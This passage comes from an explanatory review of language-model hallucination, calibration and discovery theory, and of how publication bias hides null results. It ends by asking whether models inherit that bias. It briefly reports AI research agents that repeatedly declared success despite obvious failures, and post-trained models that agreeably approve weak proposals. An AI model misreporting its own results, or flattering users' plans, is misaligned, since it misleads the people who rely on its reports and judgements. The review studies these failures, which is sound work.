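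During pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, so it can't avoid hallucinating by simply saying "I don't know". If writers seldom admit ignorance about a subject, a model that imitates them well seldom will either. A developer can change this after pretraining. A system that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models.

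"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to the tests that developers use. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that admitting ignorance might earn less than a fair answer containing falsehoods. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that is only 5% confident in its best guess still scores higher on average by guessing.

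Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. For a model with confidence p, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.2 points if the threshold is 50% and −0.6 points if it is 75%. Asking the same question at several thresholds would show roughly how confident the model is without requiring it to state a percentage.

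### Calibrated output and calibrated confidence

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is about how often a model generates each statement, not its confidence in the statement. So a model doesn't have to choose between calibrated probabilities and true statements, though the title could suggest that it does.

About 20% of the crude generator's output is false, but it would be easy to label each statement with a confidence of 100% if the generator is repeating a fact from training and almost zero if it made the statement up. These labels would have a calibration error close to zero and an AUROC close to 1. Conversely, a model that only repeats facts from its training data, but gives each one 60% confidence, produces no falsehoods and is badly underconfident.

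Similarly, a conjecture offered at 50% is not an error. If a chemist proposes ten compounds, gives each a 50% chance of being stable, and five turn out to be stable, the chemist is perfectly calibrated even though five proposals were false. Nobody would call the false ones hallucinations unless the chemist had presented them as established. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating such probabilities can sound unnatural, for example when a model gives someone's birthday and adds that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model might do better to abstain in that case, but a scientist who wants ideas to test would often prefer a conjecture with its probability.

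The monofact bound therefore does not limit how well a model can judge its own statements. But under the regularity assumption, the model has little basis for distinguishing among unseen statements, because they all have the same tiny chance of being true.

### Statements that the evidence favours

That assumption does not hold in science, where a chemist who knows thousands of compounds can say that some untested formulas are much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) revises the theory to allow for this. It defines a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's original assumptions, a model would almost never produce one.

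The revised theory sorts statements into three groups. Observed statements appear in the training data. Candidate statements do not, but the data makes them plausible, with a probability of being true between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. The rest are arbitrary statements, almost all of which are false. If α is 20% and β is 70%, for example, a formula that closely follows a known chemical pattern might be a candidate, while a random string of elements would be arbitrary.

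Let γ be the average probability that a candidate is true, weighted by how often the model generates each one. A fraction γ of the candidates it generates will then be discoveries and the rest will be falsehoods, so

discoveries / falsehoods among candidates = γ / (1 − γ)

The model should make one discovery for every falsehood if γ is 50%, and one for every nine if γ is 10%. A cautious model can improve the ratio by keeping to the candidates most likely to be true, but these are also the least surprising. Whatever the ratio, the model's stated confidence would still be calibrated if it gave each candidate its actual probability of being true.

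The monofact rate, μ, comes in because discoveries have to come from the missing mass. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, which are small in large datasets, the theory limits the expected share of the model's output that consists of discoveries to

α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ expected discoveries ≤ β(μ + c)

where c is the miscalibration and ρ is the leakage, the fraction of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, miscalibration is 2%, half of the unseen statements are arbitrary, and candidates have between a 20% and a 70% chance of being true. Discoveries should then make up between 1.8% and 15.4% of the output. If all the unseen statements were arbitrary, the lower limit would be zero.

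These limits also hold only if no group of statements used to define calibration mixes candidates with observed facts. The bigger practical problem, as Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge, is that α and β are hard to estimate. Nobody can yet calculate the limits for a real model, so the experiments test only whether discoveries increase with the monofact rate.

### Discovering materials and DNA edits

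Uzunoglu and colleagues used two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whose training cutoffs were in June and August 2024. They trained the models further on datasets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points, and kept the number of examples the same.

In the materials task, the model had to give an exact chemical formula from a set of elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal's geometry that did not identify the atoms. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025. For this task, a monofact was a set of elements that occurred only once in the training data. Water and hydrogen peroxide would count as two occurrences of the same set.

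The models first learned from 10,000 examples to give the formula directly, and then from another 4,000 that included written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote that reasoning with access to the correct answers.

In the DNA task, the models had to find a single change to a 200-base sequence that would produce given changes in gene activity in three types of human cell. The data appeared in October 2024, after both models' cutoffs, and the researchers held out random examples for testing. Sequences rarely repeat exactly, so a training example counted as a monofact if it shared no stretch of more than 150 bases with any other.

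The success rate rose with the monofact rate in both tasks, for both models and after both stages of training. This held whether the model had one attempt per question or sixteen. The table shows the percentage of questions in the materials task that gpt-oss-20b answered exactly right in at least one of sixteen attempts.

| Monofact rate in training | With crystal geometry | Without crystal geometry |
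|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain is modest, and most of it comes in the upper half of the range. Even with no monofacts, the model found more than three-quarters as many formulas as it did with only monofacts. It had presumably learned a good deal of chemistry in pretraining, and the experiment controlled only the data used afterwards.

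Exact recovery is a strict standard, because a different material that would have met the requirements still counts as a miss. It is also a limited kind of discovery, because each answer was already in a database by the time of the test and the question specified which elements to use.

The benefit of more monofacts could come from greater variety in the dataset. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built datasets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 sets of elements, and varied the monofact rate from 0% to 40%. Success still rose with the monofact rate, so the number of different sets can't be the whole explanation. But the datasets also differed in how the examples were spread across the sets. With no monofacts, every set had two examples. At a 40% rate, 4,000 sets had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. Some of the benefit could have come from having more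 examples of a few sets.

Success was higher when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, but it still rose with the monofact rate at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Training on DNA sequences with more monofacts generally helped with materials if the model also trained on materials data, but made no consistent difference otherwise.

Training gpt-oss-20b on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once removed the trend, and its success rate on materials stayed roughly flat as the monofact rate rose. Calibration error, which had been nearly constant after a single pass, now increased with the monofact rate. The theory predicts this pattern, because miscalibration lowers the minimum number of discoveries. However, repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise its examples, which could separately reduce discoveries and worsen calibration.

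The theory and the experiment also use different kinds of calibration. The theorem concerns how closely a model's output matches the frequencies in real text, whereas the researchers compared the consistency of the model's output over its sixteen attempts with its accuracy. Their measurement is arguably more useful to someone deciding which formula to test, but it does not show that the theorem's condition held.

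Another part of the study gives some evidence that consistency reflects how much information the model has. Given only the elements, gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 13.7 different formulas in sixteen attempts and found the right one for 13.9% of questions. Given all of Claude's reasoning, which nearly gave away the answer, it produced an average of 1.4 different formulas and found the right one for 97.3%. A model with sensible confidence should become more consistent in this way as its information improves.

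The theory also predicts that discoveries and falsehoods should rise together. They did on unseen materials from the November 2024 database, which came from the same source as the training examples. On the later materials, 98–99% of the model's answers were already outside the training data at every monofact rate, so that share could hardly grow, and discoveries increased because falsehoods decreased. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the kinds of material being added, and note that the monofact rate estimates the missing mass only for the source that produced the training sample. The theorem does not explain the rise in discoveries on later materials, although that rise is encouraging.

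### What the sampling process never records

The dependence on the source matters much more for facts that never enter the written record. Kalai and Vempala assume that every true fact has some chance of appearing in the text. Their bound would be the same without this assumption, because a fact with no chance of appearing adds nothing to the missing mass. Good–Turing estimates how much a sampling process has missed by chance, so it can't measure what the process never records.

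In the earlier example, journals published results for 34 of 100 hypotheses and left out the other 66. If the training text mentions each published result several times, in the original paper and then in reviews and news stories, none of them is a monofact, so the estimated missing mass is zero. That estimate is about right for further published text, which would repeat the same 34 results. But it doesn't account for the 66 unpublished results, nearly all of them null. The overlap condition fails for these because a sample of published text can't include results that journals left out.

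Collecting more text would lower the monofact rate, because facts that had appeared once would appear again, but the 66 results would stay hidden. A high monofact rate is good evidence that there is much more to learn about a subject, but a low one shows only that the same sources contain little else that is new. Estimating the number of missing results requires information from outside the text.

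## How much research goes unpublished

To count missing results, researchers need a list of studies compiled before their results were known. Some funders and drug regulators keep such lists. Comparing them with what journals later published shows how much publication depends on the result. The earlier example assumed that journals publish 90% of positive results and 10% of null results.

### Experiments followed from funding to print

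Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Other researchers review each proposal, and the sample has to be large enough to detect a real effect, so a null result is unlikely to mean only that the study was too small. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. It classed a result as strong if the tests supported most or all of the experimenters' hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

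| Result | Experiments | Written up | Published | Share of write-ups published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 87 (96%) | 56 (62%) | 64% |
| Mixed | 82 | 72 (88%) | 40 (49%) | 56% |
| Null | 48 | 17 (35%) | 10 (21%) | 59% |

Strong results were published about 40 percentage points more often than null ones, and were written up 60 points more often. Once a paper was written, its result made little difference to its chances of publication, so most of the selection came from researchers rather than journals. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication and nine had moved on to other work. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples than those behind their unpublished null results.

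The problem may have eased since then. Moniz, Druckman and Freese surveyed people who applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018 for *Knowledge Production Processes* (2023). Among the 107 funded experiments in their sample, researchers had published 75% of the statistically significant results (those that chance alone would seldom produce) and 46% of the others. They had not written up 28% of the nonsignificant results, compared with 65% in the earlier group. Journals accepted about four-fifths of submissions, whether or not the results were significant.

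The two studies sorted results differently, which could explain much of the improvement. Moniz and colleagues had no mixed category and asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was significant. If all 82 mixed experiments in the earlier group had counted as nonsignificant, 38% of that group's nonsignificant results would have been published and 32% unwritten, which is close to the later figures. Some of the mixed experiments would presumably have counted as significant, so the true improvement probably lies between that small difference and the one in the unadjusted figures.

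### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They must also specify their analysis in advance and submit the raw data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched the journals for each trial.

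Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, three were published as negative or questionable, and 11 were published in articles that conveyed a positive result. Nine of those 11 articles left out the result for the outcome that the researchers had originally chosen as the main test of the drug. Anyone reading the journals would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA had judged 38 of 74 positive, or 51%.

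Unpublished trials explain only about half of that difference. The FDA judged 73% of the 51 published trials positive. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles raised it to 94%. The drugs' measured benefit over placebo followed a similar pattern. In the FDA's data, it averaged 0.31 standard deviations across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones. In the journal articles, it averaged 0.41.

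All 12 drugs had won approval, so the comparison leaves out any antidepressants that companies tested and abandoned, which may have had more negative results. In an update covering newer antidepressants, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones. That is a large improvement on three out of 36, but more than half of the negative trials were still unpublished or misreported.

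### Articles accepted before the results exist

A Registered Report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers know their results, so the results can't affect the decision. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

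If Registered Reports showed what psychologists find before any selection, ordinary publication would multiply the odds of a positive result by about 30. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, such as earlier findings they want to check. The comparison also can't separate unpublished nulls from false positives, which researchers can produce by trying several analyses and reporting one that gives a positive result. Scheel and colleagues think a reduction in either problem could plausibly explain the lower rate of positive results in Registered Reports.

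### A census of political science

Few fields have a list of every study that researchers tried, but published results can be counted. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to classify 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 political science journals. In a validation sample, the model missed fewer of the features they were looking for than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and 18% reported a null one. Only 1.7% reported just null results.

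To tell whether 1.7% is surprisingly low, one has to know how often political scientists get null results in the first place. Briggs and colleagues assume that three-quarters of the hypotheses they test are true, and that a test has a 25% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. The share of tests that give a significant result is then

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 20%

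The other 80% of tests give null results. If each study includes five independent tests, about 328 out of 1,000 studies (0.8⁵) have no significant results and 672 have at least one. If all 672 are published with a significant result in the abstract, only about 12 of the other 328 (3.8%) can have been published for null-only abstracts to be as rare as they are. Studies with a significant result would then be about 26 times as likely to be published as studies without one.

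That ratio depends heavily on the number of tests per study. It would be more than 200 with one test and less than seven with ten, because few studies with ten tests would find nothing significant. Looking at individual results rather than whole studies, Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as nonsignificant ones to enter the published record, across a range of plausible assumptions.

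The model doesn't imply that 96% of null studies went unpublished, because a researcher who finds nothing can also run further analyses until one is significant, or report the null result in the body of a paper about something else. Briggs and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The share of null-only abstracts barely changed, from 1.8% in 2010–2014 to 1.7% in 2020–2024, even though many more authors were sharing their data by then. It was higher, at 6.3%, in studies with plans registered in advance. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* had the highest share of any journal, at 13%. Political science doesn't seem unusual. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fewer than 2 in 100 articles on prognostic markers, or on animal models of stroke, reported null findings.

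The measurements give very different answers about how strong the selection is.

| Evidence | Positive results | Null or negative results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS 2002–2012, published | 62% | 21% | 3 |
| TESS 2012–2018, published | 75% | 46% | 1.7 |
| Older antidepressants, published in any form | 97% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Older antidepressants, published accurately | 97% | 8% | 12 |
| Political science, inferred from abstracts | 100% (assumed) | 4% | 26 |

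Where researchers could check whether each study was published, positive results were two or three times as likely to appear. The ratio is much higher when the measure also reflects how authors presented their results. This suggests that a good deal of the distortion is in published papers rather than in the absence of unpublished ones. But null results from TESS experiments may be more likely to be published than most. Franco and colleagues point out that the researchers who ran these experiments worked hard to obtain the data and had more reason than most to publish a null.

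### Missing results that are not null

Missing results are not necessarily null. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) extracted 5,048 hypotheses from 317 entries in the American Economic Association's register of planned randomised trials. Eight to nine years after registration, only 42% of the hypotheses had a publicly available result. Of those results, 64% were null, which would be very surprising if economists were mainly hiding null results.

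Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then contacted some of the authors about the missing results. The results these authors supplied were null about as often as those already available. Authors also explained why results were missing for 653 hypotheses. For about half of these, no result existed because the intervention had failed or never happened, or because nobody had collected the data. For another 20%, the authors had not yet analysed their data, and for 19% they had too little data for a useful test. However, the new results came from only 27 studies, and authors who were hiding null results may have been less likely to reply.

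These findings are compatible with the political science census because the two projects counted different things. The economics trials had an average of 16 hypotheses each, so a paper could report ten nulls in its tables and mention only its two significant results in the abstract. Economics also showed some sign of selection by result, as nulls made up 67% of the available results in working papers but 51% in the five most prestigious journals.

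Losing results because a flood stopped a trial doesn't make the remaining results too positive. Having 58% of results missing could therefore harm calibration less than having a much smaller share missing, if that smaller share were all null results.

### What replication rates measure

Replication projects repeat published studies to see whether the findings hold up. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites two well-known examples, in which researchers replicated about 36% of 100 psychology studies and 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies. Projects that sample only published papers can't count the unpublished ones, though people often mention their replication rates alongside publication bias. In the earlier example of 100 hypotheses, every test gave the right answer, so all 34 published results would replicate even though the other 66 are missing from the literature.

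A low replication rate also doesn't show that most findings are false. Under the assumptions that Briggs and colleagues made about political science, 15 out of 16 significant results reflect a real effect. But if someone repeated the studies behind those significant results at the same size, only 24% would be significant again, because each test has a 25% chance of detecting a real effect. Replicators often use larger samples to avoid this problem, but published effects tend to be overestimates, so a sample that looks large enough may still be too small. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* likewise argues that low replication rates don't imply that most of science is wrong.

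### Chauhan's null result gap

*Dead Science Walking* is about AI systems that propose and test scientific hypotheses. Chauhan argues that such systems will inherit the bias of the literature and make it worse, and measures that bias with a quantity called the null result gap:

Δ = P(presented as positive | published) − P(true | published)

Here "true" includes findings that replicate. For psychology, Chauhan supposes that about 92% of published hypotheses are presented as successful and uses the 36% replication rate as the share that are true, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimated gap is 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

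Chauhan's gap measures how far the literature overstates its own findings. Chauhan introduces it as a comparison between the literature and all the hypotheses in a field, but both probabilities in the formula are about published hypotheses. The gap would be zero in the example with 66 missing results, because 27 of the 34 published hypotheses are presented as positive and the same 27 are true. If journals published every result but a fifth of all hypotheses were false positives, the gap would be 0.20. Despite the gap's name, overstated findings are a different problem from missing studies, though still a serious one, as the antidepressant articles show.

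The estimates are rough, and Chauhan presents them as orders of magnitude. Chauhan treats a replication rate as the share of findings that are true, which can be badly wrong, as the arithmetic above shows. The 11-of-53 figure behind the drug discovery estimate comes from preclinical cancer research, so the estimates of 0.60 and 0.35 cover overlapping fields, yet one is nearly twice the other.

Chauhan then argues that an AI system could amplify the gap at three stages: when it retrieves papers, when it summarises them and when it evaluates the resulting ideas. Multiplying assumed factors for the three stages gives

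1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Nobody has measured these factors in a working system. The first is partly inspired by the 40-point publication gap in the TESS study, but that gap arose when authors decided what to write up, before any system searched for papers. Chauhan also gives a better reason to expect bias at this stage. Searches rely on titles and abstracts, where authors often leave out negative findings. With lower factors of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the product is 1.52.

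Chauhan argues that the exact number matters less than the fact that the biases compound. However, the index's definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so it could never show a system correcting the bias, for example by searching for failed replications. The paper also uses the same symbol for the product alone and for the product multiplied by the gap, which comes to 1.22 for psychology. The 1.22 can't be an enlarged gap, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chauhan describes the measure as an index and not a probability, but the 2.18 is best read as an illustration of how small biases could compound.

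### Where selection is weak, and what nobody writes down

Selection by result is weakest where studies are registered before they have results, but registers differ in what they contain. The FDA holds both the plans and the data for its trials, so Turner and colleagues could recover the missing results. The economics register reliably lists only the questions, so researchers can count the missing answers but can't tell what they are.

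Chauhan suggests that the gap may also be much smaller in parts of mathematics, but does not estimate it. In formal mathematics, a computer program checks every step of a proof, so false theorems should be very rare. Publication probably also depends little on which way a result turns out, since mathematicians can publish a disproof of an important conjecture as readily as a proof. They seldom publish failed attempts, but these are usually only weak evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

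Failed attempts go unpublished in other fields too, and many end before producing a result. Of the 437 TESS proposals in the later survey that failed to win funding, applicants abandoned 113, about a quarter. When an economist cannot deliver a planned intervention, we learn nothing about whether the intervention works, but a record of the failure would be very useful to the next person who tries to deliver it.

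Practical know-how is even harder to find in print. Before Briggs and colleagues began their census, four graduate students spent months practising on pilot articles and started 35 email threads about unclear definitions. The published codebook contains the resulting rules, but someone applying them to another field would also benefit from knowing which cases caused the arguments. No register lists this kind of knowledge, so researchers cannot estimate how much is missing the way they can for drug trials.

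## Whether models inherit the bias of published research

Journals over-represent successful drugs, so a language model that learned about medicine mainly from them might overestimate the next drug's chances. But its training text also includes trial registers, failed replications and a great deal of writing about publication bias, so it could have learned to correct for this. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that exercising self-control temporarily leaves people with less of it. Many studies supported the theory before a large 2016 replication across several laboratories found little sign of the effect. An AI system that finds only the earlier papers could recommend interventions based on the theory, while one that also finds the replication could warn against them.

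If models inherit the bias, they should overpredict positive results, and do so more in fields where publication is more selective. In the older TESS survey experiments, positive results were three times as likely as nulls to be published. At that ratio, in a field where 30% of hypotheses are true, a model that treated the published record as representative would estimate that 56% are true. At the ratio of 1.7 from the newer TESS experiments, it would estimate 42%. Many things could make a model too optimistic, but an excess that grew with the strength of selection would be good evidence that publication bias was responsible.

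### A proposed test on clinical trials

Lee proposed a direct test in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (April 2026). Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, and show several models only the information available at the start of each trial, such as the drug, the disease and the trial's design. Each model would estimate the probability of success, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the outcomes. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test by early December 2026.

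Lee expects models to give overly high probabilities of success to the trials that failed. That finding alone would not show a bias, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster that assigns every trial the base rate gives the failed trials a probability well above zero. AUROC, which Lee also proposes to measure, depends only on ranking and would miss a uniform bias. Comparing the average prediction with the success rate over all the trials would be most informative. The trials would also need to have ended after the model's training cutoff, so that its training data could not include the results.

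Lee also suggests comparing medical subfields to see whether models make larger errors where publication bias is greater. This could provide evidence about the cause, but the way bias is measured can create a misleading correlation. For example, two subfields' journals might both report 90% positive results, although drugs succeed 20% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. If publication bias is the reported rate minus the actual success rate, it is 70 points in the first subfield and 30 in the second. A model that ignored the literature and always answered 50% would be 30 points too high in the first and 10 points too low in the second. Its errors would rise with publication bias because both calculations subtract the subfield's actual success rate. Comparing subfields with similar success rates but different publication habits would avoid this problem.

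The closest recent work on trials, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), audits forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials will be completed, not of whether the drugs work. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to predict trial outcomes, but those models learned from the outcomes themselves, so their predictions reveal little about what a model learns from journals.

### Predicting experiments with simulated participants

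Most of the evidence comes from social science, where researchers can ask a model to play the participants in an experiment. The economist Steve Bickley describes one such study, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in *Nature* in 2026. It used 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer under each condition, and the researchers calculated each effect from those answers as they would from real ones.

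The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work with slightly different data. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was not just remembering results. It was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. On a second set of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

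Although the correlation was high, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. If a message raises support for a policy by 3 points and a model predicts 6, the squared error is 9, the same as for predicting no effect. A model that ranked every message perfectly and doubled every effect would therefore have the same squared error as one that always predicted no effect, but halving its predictions would correct them completely.

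Publication bias could explain the doubling of effect sizes. Published effects tend to be too large, so a model that learned typical effect sizes from journals would overestimate effects in preregistered experiments. But another study suggests that simulation inflates effects for other reasons.

Cui Ziyan, Zhou Huaikang and Li Ning ran 156 published experiments from psychology and management on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects. They also produced significant effects in 68–83% of the cases where the human experiments had found none.

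That range may overstate how often the models are wrong, because a null result in a human experiment does not prove that there is no effect. Under the assumptions that Briggs and colleagues made about political science, about 70% of null results come from tests that missed a real effect. The experiments in this study may have been better at detecting effects, in which case more of the models' extra findings would be false. Nobody can tell how many are false without larger human experiments.

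All three models produced larger effects than the original experiments had. If the models had simply absorbed the published effect sizes, they should have roughly matched them, even if those sizes were too large. Something besides publication bias therefore probably contributed to the larger effects.

Li thinks the cause is that simulated people vary too little. Simulated answers all come from the same model, whereas real participants have many different thoughts to distract them. For example, the average answers of two groups of 100 people might differ by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time, so the result would not be significant. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, chance would do so about once in 200 times.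 The same difference would then be highly significant, and three times as large when measured in standard deviations.

But Li reports that the raw difference between the group averages was larger too, which low variation cannot explain. So the models must also have reacted more strongly to the scenarios than people did.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that simulations predict the direction of an effect better than its size. The study used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy decisions by groups of equals and by leaders with advisers. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons, but could be too large or too small. The human experiments dated from 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included reports of them.

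All these studies infer a prediction from simulated answers. None of them shows what probability the models would have given if asked directly whether the experiment would work, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

### Approving weak research proposals

Asking a model to judge research directly avoids the problems of simulation. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments but removing the results. They classed 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound based on ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, and left out papers with middling scores. They then asked 12 models whether each proposal was sound.

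Because the reviewers had seen the full papers, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. They also tried a stricter prompt, which told models to reject anything not clearly strong, and a system that searches the literature before scoring a proposal.

| Test | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
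| Standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 points |
| Strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 points |
| Standard prompt, judged against the 327 expert verdicts | 64.8% | 91.1% | 26.3 points |
| Literature-search system at its strictest setting, on a subset | 65.7% | 73.3% | 7.6 points |

With the standard prompt, the models approved about 84% of the proposals, although only 58% were sound. The strict prompt reduced the approval rate to 29%, but the gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals hardly changed. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how readily the models approve proposals by default, which a developer can change. Widening that small gap would be harder.

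The models also varied widely around the average. Llama 3.3 70B approved 98% of the unsound proposals, while GPT-5.4, released in 2026, approved 35%. But the strict prompt made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal.

Ho and colleagues checked several other explanations. The models were probably not relying on memory of the papers, because they approved 77% of the unsound proposals from 2026 when their training had ended too early to include them. Increasing model size did not fix the problem either. Within the Qwen3.5 family, a model with 2 billion parameters approved 69% of the unsound proposals, and one with 35 billion approved 81%. Nor were the models approving everything. GPT-5.4 often missed subtle flaws but caught glaring ones. When the researchers gave 100 sound proposals experiments that did not fit their hypotheses, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

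Publication bias is one possible reason for this leniency, since a model that has mostly read finished papers has seen few plans that researchers abandoned as flawed. But judging a method is a different task from predicting a result, and a model could approve a flawed plan simply because it missed the flaw.

Experience with AI research agents gives a more direct hint that the lack of published failures matters. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed, and the agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. The paper also quotes the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro too confident in the power of existing methods. They were not surprised, because mathematicians seldom publish explanations of why an obvious strategy fails. This gap in the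 literature could plausibly cause overconfidence, but the explanation rests on their observations, not on an experiment.

### Failing to propose null hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, looked at an earlier stage of research, when scientists decide what to test. They collected 121,640 preprints from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, they gave 26 models its background and the puzzle it addressed, and asked for as many hypotheses as the paper contained.

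The researchers counted how often hypotheses predicted no effect. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. Giving models more of the paper or letting them search the web did not close the gap. Part of the gap could exist because the authors may have had preliminary results that no model could see.

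Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one explanation for why models rarely propose null hypotheses. But human authors rarely propose them either, so a model could avoid them without overestimating the rate of positive results. If one hypothesis in a hundred predicts no effect and a model always proposes the most common kind, it will never propose a null. A model could also propose only positive hypotheses and still be calibrated if it gave them suitably low probabilities. The study shows that models would make poor sources of null hypotheses, but it did not measure whether they overestimate the chance that an effect exists.

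Models could still make publication bias worse. Bao and colleagues examined almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that included a null statement had been rising, but it fell in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When a model polished 100,000 older abstracts, it did not remove their null statements, so editing alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers could not identify which papers had used AI, and other changes in research may have contributed. If AI was responsible, future models will learn from a literature with even fewer null results.

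### Post-training and agreeable answers

Developers often reward models for answers that people like, which can make them too agreeable. An overly agreeable model might praise a weak proposal or predict that a user's experiment will work, regardless of the journal articles in its training data. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with its post-trained version.

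Comparisons of base and post-trained models give little support to agreeableness as the main cause. Bao and colleagues found that base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than post-trained models. Ho and colleagues found that the base and post-trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model judged proposals similarly, although they compared only one pair. At least some of the leniency therefore seems to be present before post-training.

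Post-training affects optimism, but not always in the same direction. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Fourteen models favoured good outcomes, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models favoured bad ones. Post-training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. These models were probably trained on much of the same scientific literature, so publication bias cannot easily explain why they lean in opposite directions.

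Post-training could also affect the results of simulated experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management and describes instruction tuning, a form of post-training, as a key factor in reproducing the published findings. Its explanation is that models learn human judgement from the preferences and responses used in this training. If so, post-training could make a model better at predicting experiments even though it also makes the model more agreeable.

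A bias found in a base model could have causes other than missing null results. Pretraining text includes hopeful grant proposals, press releases and introductions in which authors explain why their idea should work. Even if journals published every null result, a model would still be trained on this text. Models can also exaggerate evidence they are given. Chauhan cites research in which models' summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to broaden the claims.

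### Human scientists make the same mistake

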